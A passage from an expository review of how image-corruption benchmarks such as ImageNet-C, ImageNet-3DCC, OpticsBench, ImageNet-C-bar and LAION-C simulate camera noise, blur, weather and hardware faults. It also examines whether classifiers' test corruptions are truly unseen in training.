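$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}}=\sqrt{N},$$

which is 10 for 100 photons and 100 for 10,000. More light brings more noise in absolute terms but less in relation to the signal, so grain is most visible in dark pictures. The electronics add read noise, whose size does not depend on the light. The simulation in *RAW-Adapter* combines the two sources. If $x$ is the raw value without noise, the variance has the form

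$$\sigma^2(x)=\sigma_{\text{read}}^2+kx,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the photon noise.

ImageNet-C simulates Gaussian noise by adding an independent random number to every colour value of the finished picture, with the same spread in a shadow as on a white wall. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) contrasts this kind of noise with real sensor noise, whose variance grows with the amount of light.

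The contrast is weaker in finished pictures than in raw data, because the ISP applies a tone curve that brightens the shadows. A typical curve is close to a square root, $y=\sqrt{x}$, with $x$ running from 0 to 1. Its slope is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, so raw noise of size $s$ becomes noise of about $s/(2\sqrt{x})$ in the finished picture. Photon noise is proportional to $\sqrt{x}$, which cancels the root in the slope and makes the noise about equally strong at every brightness. Read noise is constant in the raw data, so it ends up ten times as strong at 1% of full brightness as at 100%. Noise of uniform strength therefore matches the strength of real grain fairly well in a well-lit picture but poorly in deep shadow. ImageNet-C's "shot noise" treats the finished pixel value as a photon count, which makes the bright areas noisiest, so in this respect it is less realistic than the Gaussian noise.

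The texture of the noise is a bigger difference. Demosaicing spreads a random error in one sensor pixel to the pixels around it. Noise reduction then smooths the grain, often along with fine detail, and compression alters what is left. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) notes that each of these steps can introduce its own distortions. Real low-light pictures often have soft blotches where the benchmark has sharp, independent dots, so a good benchmark score is only weak evidence that a classifier can handle real low-light noise.

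Simulations match real cameras more closely if they add noise before the ISP processes the image. *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on image processing for robots, simulates a short exposure by scaling down the raw values, adding photon and read noise, and scaling the values back up. If a pixel collects 100 photons instead of 10,000, its photon noise is 10% of the signal instead of 1%. Multiplying by 100 restores the brightness but also multiplies the noise, so the percentage stays the same. However, the protocol leaves out the Bayer mosaic, so it doesn't reproduce the way demosaicing spreads errors between pixels.

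*RAW-Adapter* also works on raw data, with 17 corruptions that include fog, blur and sensor damage. It leaves out ISP faults, such as a wrong white balance, and its tests cover object detection and segmentation, not classification. Labelled raw photographs are scarce. The two datasets it corrupts contain 4,259 and 1,153 images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. If only processed images are available, software can first estimate the raw data by reversing the ISP's steps, as *A Physically-Grounded Attack* does with randomly chosen camera settings, but this does not recover detail that the camera's processing removed.

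### Blur

A lens turns each point of light in the scene into a small spot, whose shape is the lens's point spread function. The defocus blur in ImageNet-C uses the same disk for every point and every colour. In a real photograph, the size of the spot depends on how far the object is from the plane of focus, so a mug can be sharp in front of a blurred wall. Motion blur also varies with distance, and when a camera moves sideways, nearby objects smear further across the picture than distant ones.

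*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) describes corruptions that take distance into account. A neural network estimates the depth of each part of an ordinary photograph. To simulate defocus, the software divides the scene into layers by depth, keeps either the near or the far part sharp, blurs each layer according to its distance from that part and recombines the layers. To simulate camera motion, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, computes the views along a short path, fills the gaps that open up behind objects and combines the views.

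ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, has 12 corruptions: near and far focus, two directions of camera motion, depth-dependent fog, two kinds of sensor noise, flash, reduced colour depth, two kinds of video compression and transmission errors. Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues chose its strength so that both have the same average SSIM at each severity level.

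Networks that do well on ImageNet-C mostly do well on ImageNet-3DCC too, but the gaps between networks change. For example, ANT, a network trained to resist noise, had a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C than AugMix, a network trained on mixtures of altered images, but the two were about equal on ImageNet-3DCC.

Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their defocus by comparing it with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for photorealistic effects. They produced 200 pictures with each method and ran a network that estimates surface orientation on them. Its errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80, and the correlation was much lower for ImageNet-C's plain defocus blur. In a second test, on 1,280 pictures, the errors with estimated depth and with true depth correlated at 0.79. Both tests compare one simulation with another, and neither involves a classifier. They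 are stronger evidence for the method's geometry than for its agreement with photographs.

Even when the focus is right, lenses blur pictures through aberrations caused by the shape, material and arrangement of the glass. These aberrations tend to get worse towards the edge of the frame. They also differ between colours, which leaves reddish and bluish fringes along the edges of objects. Cheap mass-produced cameras have more aberrations, and heat and ageing can add to them.

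In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) simulated four kinds of lens aberration in a benchmark named OpticsBench. They described how a lens deforms a light wave using a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials. For each test they picked one shape, computed the spot it produces in red, green and blue light, and blurred the picture with that spot. They matched the spots in size to the five levels of defocus blur in ImageNet-C, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the spots' shape and colour.

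*Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), a larger study, tested whether networks rank in the same order on these aberrations as on the plain disk. It used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among networks not specially trained for robustness, $\tau$ was 0.36 for defocus combined with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil, which produces a three-pointed spot, and 0.06 for coma, which produces a comet-shaped spot. If no networks tie, a $\tau$ of 0.36 means that 68% of all pairs of networks come in the same order on both tests, and 0.06 means 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Networks with nearly equal accuracy swap places easily, so a low $\tau$ does not prove large differences in accuracy, but the disk test is still a poor way to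 choose a network for a lens with coma.

The 2025 study also used the designs of 100 real photographic lenses, selected from 718 published designs to cover the whole range of quality. The researchers traced light through each design to calculate its blur at five distances from the centre, and tested 12 networks on 5,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The table lists some of the results.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | 100 lens designs (%) | OpticsBench (%) |
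|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| Vision transformer, large | 81.9 | 69.4 | 56.1 |
| MobileNet v3 | 77.3 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 48.3 |

The average loss was 10.2 points at the centre of the lens and another 7.4 points at the edge. The large vision transformer ranked first of the 12 models on OpticsBench but sixth on the lens designs. The much heavier blur in OpticsBench probably explains part of this change. Müller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that real blur is usually smaller than the blur at the benchmark's higher levels, except on small objects such as distant pedestrians.

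The lens simulation also leaves out sensor noise, the ISP, flare and distance. It treats each small picture as a section of a larger frame and applies the same blur throughout that section. Ignoring distance is reasonable for some cameras, because all objects beyond the hyperfocal distance are about equally sharp. For car lenses, this distance is only several metres.

The mismatch between disk-shaped blur and lens blur also appears in training. Müller and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 network on the blur from OpticsBench, which raised its average accuracy on pictures with that blur by 21.7 points. The gain was smallest on disk-shaped blur, which the training had not included.

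### Fog, rain and darkness

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. Kar and colleagues use the standard formula

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the clear picture at pixel $x$, $A$ the colour of the scattered light, $d(x)$ the distance and $\beta$ the density of the fog. The factor $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If it is 80% at 10 metres, it is 33% at 50 metres and 11% at 100 metres. The fog in ImageNet-C has no such link to distance, since the software lays a random pattern over the whole picture. An object close to the camera can therefore get as much fog as the horizon.

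The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the scattered light has a single colour. These assumptions may be good enough by day. At night, street lamps and headlights have a bright glow around them, which the formula does not produce.

Most simulations draw rain as streaks. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about driving scenes, draws lines and applies motion blur to them. In heavy rain, distant drops merge into a haze, so *RAW-Adapter* combines streaks with the fog formula. The length of a real streak also depends on exposure time, which a pattern from a software library does not reflect.

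Darkness is hard to simulate by dimming a finished photograph because the photograph keeps detail that a camera in the dark would not have recorded. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 brightness levels. If a scene that just fills this range receives a hundredth of the light at the same camera settings, only about 41 levels remain. Brightening the picture later spreads these levels out but doesn't create new ones. Detail is also lost when a bright area reaches the sensor's maximum, and *RawVLA* notes that no later adjustment can recover it. If the sky in the original photograph is pure white, for example, software cannot show the clouds that a shorter exposure would have captured.

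*RAW-Adapter* avoids some of these problems by dimming the raw data to between 5 and 40% before adding noise. It also combines darkness with lens flare, the streaks and spots that lamps cause inside a lens. The shape of real flare depends on the position of the lamp and on scratches and dust on the glass, but the simulation uses one of ten ready-made patterns.

### Dirt, damaged sensors and transmission faults

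*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* imitates water on the lens by drawing transparent circles and blurring the picture. For dirt, it blurs the picture inside a randomly placed ellipse. A real drop acts as a small extra lens. It sits too close to be in focus, so its outline is soft and changes with the aperture. Low sun on a dirty lens can also cast a pale haze over the entire picture, even where there is no dirt.

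*RAW-Adapter* models an old sensor in which failed rows or readout circuits leave black lines and overactive receivers leave white dots. Many ISPs detect such dots and replace them with an average of their neighbours, but an undetected dot spreads during demosaicing. Software that sets some pixels of a finished picture to black or white simulates neither the correction nor the spreading.

Transmission faults are easier to imitate because they damage a file that software can produce exactly. Kar and colleagues turn a photograph into a short video, encode it with the common H.265 codec, introduce errors into the data and take one frame from the result. This reproduces how a few wrong bits can ruin a large region of the frame. The main remaining uncertainty is how often errors occur on a particular link and whether they come singly or in clusters.

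Severity levels are also uneven in simulations of hardware faults. Becker and colleagues measured 16 simulated failures of cameras, ISPs and circuit boards. "Sensor broken" had nearly the same PSNR at all five levels, and "gamma correction damage", a fault in the tone curve, left the pictures almost undamaged at level 2.

Hardware faults also persist. A broken row appears in every picture until someone replaces the sensor, and a loose cable may spoil several seconds of video. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can therefore insert faults in bursts of consecutive frames. A test on separate pictures can measure accuracy under a fault, but it doesn't show how long a system must operate without usable pictures.

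### Combined degradations and automatic exposure

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, while a dark room causes several at once. Suppose that in good light a camera needs 1/200 of a second to collect 10,000 photons per pixel, and a moving object smears over one pixel in that time. If the light drops to a sixteenth of that level, an exposure 16 times as long keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at 100 but increases the smear to 16 pixels. If the camera instead keeps the short exposure and raises the gain, it collects 625 photons per pixel and the ratio falls to 25. Four times the exposure and four times the gain give a ratio of 50 and a smear of four pixels. Many image signal processors also reduce noise more strongly at high gain, which removes more detail. Low light therefore produces blur, noise and smoothing together, and the camera's software determines how much of each appears.

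Some benchmarks combine corruptions. Wang and colleagues describe Continuously Changing Corruptions, which applies ImageNet-C corruptions in random pairs of varying strength. These pairs test whether a classifier can handle two problems at once, but they don't reproduce the links between real conditions, such as noise and low light. Random pairing can add heavy noise to a sunny scene as readily as to a night scene.

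The order in which software applies corruptions also matters, and Becker and colleagues advise testers always to report it. In a real camera, defocus and movement blur the light before the sensor adds noise, so a blurred photograph can have sharp grain. Software that adds noise before blur smooths the grain away, and the result looks more like the output of a noise filter than a badly focused photograph.

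Automatic exposure makes image degradation depend on the rest of the scene. If someone places a mug in front of a bright window, the camera shortens the exposure for the window, and the mug comes out dark and grainy even though the light on it has not changed. In a small trial, Yuan and colleagues photographed four replica objects (a dog, a frog and two cars) under three kinds of lighting. They used both automatic exposure and manual settings from a grid of six apertures, eight sensitivities and six shutter speeds. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 50% of the automatic pictures and 27% of the manual ones. Yet for each of the 12 combinations of object and lighting, at least one manual setting produced a correct classification.

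Choosing the best of so many settings in hindsight gives an optimistic result, and 12 cases are few. Still, when the light was unchanged, whether the network recognized an object often depended on the exposure. A benchmark that applies severity 3 to every picture, regardless of content, does not reproduce this effect.

### Where simulation has the advantage

Simulation gives the tester two copies of the same picture that differ only in the corruption, so any change in the prediction must come from the corruption. The label is also known, as long as the object remains recognizable. A naturally degraded photograph usually has no clean copy to compare it with, so testers can't calculate its PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

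Simulating corruptions also takes far less work than photographing them. Müller and colleagues needed about two hours on a desktop computer to produce the million pictures of OpticsBench. Repeating their test of 100 lens designs with physical lenses would require 2.5 million photographs, one for each simulated picture. Depth-dependent blur can also be simulated quickly. On one graphics processor, Kar and colleagues blurred 128 small pictures in 0.87 seconds with depth-dependent defocus and in 0.54 seconds with ordinary defocus.

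Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to photograph in large numbers. Possenti and colleagues note that public collections of difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or combined faults. Waiting for hundreds of sensors to fail in traffic is impractical, and deliberately driving with a failing camera would put people at risk. Even a rough simulation can reveal that a classifier fails when a few rows of pixels are missing.

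Testers can improve a simulation by fitting it to the camera they will use. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robotics, shows how to do this one effect at a time. It compares simulated and real pictures, using colour charts to check exposure and noise, test patterns at different distances to check defocus, and a rotating target at exposures from 30 to 130 milliseconds to check motion blur. These checks require only a few objects and no large labelled collection. Testers can also use a mismatch in one check to identify which part of the simulation to correct.

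## Checking that the test corruptions are unseen

A realistic corruption is a poor test of how a classifier handles unfamiliar damage if the classifier was trained on something similar. Keeping the test corruptions out of the training code, as developers usually do, is not enough to prevent this. Augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures, can produce almost the same effect as a test corruption under a different name. The training photographs may also contain the corruption already, because some of the photographers had shaky hands or bad cameras.

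### Augmentation that resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that simple augmentations can prepare a network for a corruption that was left out of its training. They trained several networks on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, using one basic type of alteration for each network, such as shifting, rotating or recolouring. For every training picture, they overlaid randomly altered copies. None of the networks was trained on motion blur. Yet those trained with shifts, shears or rotations made clearly fewer errors on motion-blurred pictures than a network trained on clean ones, while colour changes brought no improvement. The likely reason is that a photograph overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

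To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues compared what different alterations do to the internal responses of a neural network. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers that a trained network computes for picture $x$ in its last layer before the label scores. They describe an alteration $t$ by its average effect on these numbers over a random sample $D_S$ of pictures:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

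Two alterations are similar if they change a network's responses in nearly the same way, even if the programs that produce them have nothing in common. The network used for this measurement should be trained with only the default augmentation, so that training on the alterations under study does not affect its responses.

An augmentation scheme is harder to describe than a single alteration because it generates thousands of different ones. The distance between their average and the average test corruption predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero, because the network could learn from a few noisy pictures.

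They therefore use the distance to the closest alteration, which they call the minimal sample distance (MSD):

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\rVert .$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $A$ is a finite sample of alterations drawn from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption with its random variation. Suppose the responses were just two numbers and a corruption changed them by (4, 0) on average. If nine out of ten augmentations change them by (0, 3) and the tenth changes them by (4, 1), the average augmentation is about 4.6 away from the corruption, but the minimal sample distance is only 1.

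To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine common alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and formed every possible subset, giving $2^9=512$ augmentation schemes. For each scheme, they trained a network and drew 100,000 alterations to calculate the scheme's distance from each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They then compared the distances with the networks' errors using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes come in the same order by distance as by error and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

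The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), but low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for an average to represent it well. A small distance is therefore a useful warning that a test corruption may not be new, but a large distance is weak evidence that pixelation, JPEG compression or brightness is new.

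Adding "solarize", which creates bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur, and adding horizontal shifts did the opposite. These specific effects suggest that the correlation across schemes doesn't arise only because richer schemes train better networks in general. Among published schemes, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, was close to the noise corruptions and, less obviously, to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels.

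Training on very few augmentations that resemble the test corruptions can be enough to improve accuracy on them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* describes an experiment in its appendices with AugMix, which would normally generate about 5 million different augmentations during training. About 1,000 randomly chosen ones worked just as well on CIFAR-10-C, and the 100 or so closest to the test corruptions worked slightly better than the full scheme. Training on the most dissimilar ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. A developer therefore can't dismiss a resemblance between an augmentation and a test corruption just because the augmentation is rare.

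### A test made from dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation helps mainly through resemblance, its benefits should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to find out. They started with 30 new corruptions based on common image filters and noise patterns, each at ten severities at which people could still interpret the pictures. From these they drew 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions, and calculated how far each was from ImageNet-C:

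$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\ \min_{o\in O}\left\lVert \bar f(n)-\bar f(o)\right\rVert .$$

Here $N$ is the candidate benchmark, $O$ is ImageNet-C, and $\bar f$ is the average effect of a corruption at one severity. Comparing averages is adequate because neither corruption is a broad mixture. The formula finds the distance from each new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, then averages those distances. After repeating the procedure five times, the researchers kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance. They include a checkerboard, concentric waves, sparkles, several unusual noise textures and the rippling distortion of light passing through water.

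Every candidate benchmark also had to be about as hard as ImageNet-C, with an ordinary network's average error within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions, and any rise in error would have shown only that the images were more degraded. The researchers also fixed the selection method before they looked at how the augmentation schemes performed.

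The table gives the average error of each ResNet-50 network on both benchmarks and its improvement over the baseline, which used only default augmentation. AutoAugment applies a learned combination of common alterations, Stylized-ImageNet repaints training pictures in other visual styles, and DeepAugment alters a picture as it passes through another neural network. ANT is the adversarial noise training of Rusak and colleagues.

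| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
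| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was 4.2 points better on the new benchmark, where Patch Gaussian lost almost all its advantage over the baseline.

The new benchmark might still be harder for good networks in a way the baseline network did not reveal. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five strong networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions, including a small vision transformer whose error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. The other two did slightly worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. Because the results were mixed, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain why all seven augmentation methods did worse.

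Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain on the new benchmark even though it looks like none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so resemblance can't be the only explanation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with corruptions that affect fine texture, which are less common in the new benchmark.

Some of the remaining gains come from a corruption that is probably not new. Nearly half of AugMix's total improvement is on "blue noise sample", where its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. This corruption scatters dark pixels over a picture, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their distance measure may have failed to capture this similarity. Leaving this corruption out of the average reduces ANT's gain over the baseline from 3.8 points to 0.6.

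Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian perform about the same as the baseline (57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%). AugMix still gains about 3 points. DeepAugment and AugMix together gain 7.6 points, a little under half their improvement on ImageNet-C. Broad augmentation can therefore make a network more robust to corruptions it was not trained on, although results on ImageNet-C overstate the benefit.

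### Splitting the corruption types

Researchers normally use separate images to train a model, choose between versions of it and test the final one. Mintun and colleagues argue that corruption types need the same separation. When the goal is robustness, the augmentations are the training examples and the test corruptions are the test examples. If researchers choose between versions of an augmentation method by their ImageNet-C scores, those 15 corruptions are no longer an unseen test.

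Even with millions of test pictures, the ranking can be uncertain, because the number of independent examples is closer to the number of corruption types. AugMix's gains on the ten new types range from −1.3 to 25.4 points, with an average of 5.3. If the ten were a random sample of all possible corruptions, that average would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is hard to calculate, but a different ten could easily have given a different ranking.

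The groups need to differ in appearance as well as in name. Gaussian noise in the training group and shot noise in the test group would look too similar for the test corruption to count as unseen. If a team trains a classifier with added noise and with overlaid, shifted copies of pictures, blur would be a bad choice for the final test because the overlaid copies already look blurred. The team could use fog and low contrast to choose between versions of the classifier, and keep dirt on the lens and lost network packets for the final test. Both stages can use the same photographs, as long as the classifier has not trained on them.

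ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, there is one for each of the four corruption families, so each extra shares a family with some of the 15 main corruptions. Speckle noise resembles shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extras as a set too similar to the main benchmark to serve as a separate validation group. The same objection applies if researchers train on the 15 and test on the four.

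*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) used the four extras in this way. It presents a method for passing robustness from one network, the teacher, to another, the student. The teachers trained on the 15 main corruptions. The students trained only on clean pictures, but they also learned to imitate how the teacher's internal responses group pictures by similarity. With a ResNet-18 student and the CIFAR-100 picture collection, average accuracy over clean pictures and the four "held-out" corruptions rose from 52.0% to 57.4%.

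The experiment gives a fair idea of whether BIRD transfers robustness better than rival methods, since most of them started from the same kind of robust teacher and all were given the same test. It is weak evidence that the students can handle unfamiliar corruptions, because their teachers were trained on corruptions similar to at least two of the four. A student can benefit from its teacher's exposure to corruptions without being trained on corrupted images itself. The paper's appendix also describes trying a range of settings for each method and reporting the best performance. If the best settings were chosen by accuracy on the four corruptions, those corruptions were used for model selection as well as testing.

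Testing on several independent benchmarks is better practice. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC only to test its training method. Agreement among the three is more convincing than a good score on one, although ImageNet-3DCC shares noise, blur and fog with ImageNet-C.

### Corruptions already present in training pictures

Splitting the corruption types controls which corruptions developers add to the training pictures, but not which ones the pictures already contain. Even ImageNet's fairly good photographs contain some noise, blur and compression. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on photographs with counterparts trained on computer-generated pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached 56.3% accuracy on shot noise and 47.0% on JPEG compression, while its counterpart reached only 5.1% and 7.1%. The paper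 attributes the gap to corruptions that occur in real photographs but not in generated ones. Generated pictures differ from photographs in other ways too, so exposure to corruption may explain only part of the gap.

The problem is much larger with web-scale collections. CLIP, a widely used model, was trained to match hundreds of millions of web pictures with their captions, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Wang and colleagues warn that such models may do well on corruption benchmarks because their training data included similar effects. The claim is plausible, but finding a few blurred pictures in a collection doesn't show how much they contributed to a model's robustness. Removing them and retraining the model would be a better test.

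Two such experiments exist for changes of style, such as from photographs to drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) added ImageNet to a deduplicated web collection of 200 million pictures. They used a CLIP model to measure the similarity between each test picture and the training pictures. They then removed from the web collection every picture that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training picture was. This deleted 8.3 million pictures, but a newly trained CLIP model still reached 44.8% accuracy on the sketches, down from 50.2% before the removal. The researchers would have expected about 14% from an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs.

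Close copies of the test pictures were therefore not the main reason for CLIP's success, but many less similar sketches remained in the collection. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up with the same first author, tried to remove them all. It used automatic classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and trained CLIP on 57 million photographs. This model was about as accurate on photographs as one trained on an equally large mixed sample, but only about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the rendition tests.

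Together, the experiments suggest that a model can learn a style from pictures of other objects. The same is probably true of corruptions, so grainy pictures of buses would help a network recognize grainy pictures of dogs, but neither study tested this. The second experiment would be difficult to repeat with corruptions, because most web pictures have been compressed and there is no clear boundary between a sharp photograph and a slightly blurred one.

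*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) proposes removing pictures from robustness tests if they nearly match pictures in CLIP's training data. This prevents a model from scoring well because it was trained on nearly the same pictures, but the remaining test pictures could still contain only kinds of blur that were in the training data.

The size of the training set is also a poor guide to a model's robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest overall failure rate across six families of alterations, slightly lower than that of SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data. Training on more web images exposes a model to more corruptions, but the model's size and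 the quality of its training data also affect its robustness.

### LAION-C and distortions made to be unfamiliar

Li and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Instead of cleaning the training data, they made the distortions in LAION-C so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small unrelated ones.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
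- Vertical lines redraws the picture with short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other pictures.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels. The researchers sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. The benchmark has 273 pictures per category at each level of each distortion, or about 131,000 in total.

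Li and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, they easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C when they searched LAION-400M for the names of corruptions and related terms. Second, most models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Third, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a neural network's responses to two image collections, and found that LAION-C was farther from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40).

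Low accuracy on a corruption is weak evidence that the corruption is new to the model. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model without extra training averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 13.0% on its Gaussian noise. Yet Li and colleagues made LAION-C because web-trained models, such as CLIP, have already seen such noise. Images can also be hard to classify because little of the object is still visible.

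To check that the distorted pictures could still be classified, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from about 57% to 88%, which shows that most of the pictures still contain enough information to classify them. This gain is also better evidence that the distortions were new to the model than their difficulty alone, because a model that had already practiced on them a lot would probably have improved much less. Some earlier exposure is still possible, since a model that has seen a few mosaics may improve a great deal after seeing thousands.

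The Fréchet distance can miss corruptions that are rare in the training set, a weakness Mintun and colleagues found in distances between averages. If one web picture in ten thousand were a photo mosaic, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 of them, but they would hardly change the collection's average. The distance also depends on the choice of 16 classes, as well as on the distortions. Measuring it for clean pictures of the same classes would show how much of the distances of 70 and 40 is due to the distortions.

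Training methods can also resemble the corruptions in LAION-C. Li and colleagues suggest that some models cope well with covered objects because they were trained by masked image modelling, which means filling in hidden parts of pictures. BEiT v2, trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers. The vision transformer from the fine-tuning experiment scored 24.6% before fine-tuning, although it was slightly better on clean pictures. On geometric shapes, however, BEiT v2 scored only 11.8%, against the other model's 64.4%. Masking may have prepared BEiT v2 for stickers, but not for every kind of covering.

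### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students did the same task as the 58 models, working in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They earned a bonus for high accuracy. Their practice pictures had different distortions from the test pictures, so the test distortions were new to them as well. The table compares their accuracy with that of selected models, and guessing would give about 6%.

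| Observer (accuracy, %) | Average | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA-02-L | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
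| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |

The best models' lead over the best people comes from the luminance checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people and models were close, with people ahead on mosaics. Each student worked with only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" row combines the results of different people.

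The models' lead on shapes and stickers doesn't necessarily mean they are better at recognizing damaged objects. At the strongest level, both distortions hide more than 90% of the object on average. Li and colleagues think that models then often use the visible background, such as water around a boat. Models trained on ImageNet have seen many of its typical backgrounds, while the students had no comparable practice. A model that relies on backgrounds may fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual place. The models also made different mistakes from people. Their agreement scores were between about 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 means only chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

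A study with a different distortion and viewing time found the opposite. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people classified ImageNet pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns, choosing from ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every pattern strength. Most of the five models compared often did much worse even with the faintest pattern, except for a ResNet-50 trained on such patterns. Whether models outperform people therefore depends on the distortion and the test conditions.

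### Unfamiliar is not the same as useful

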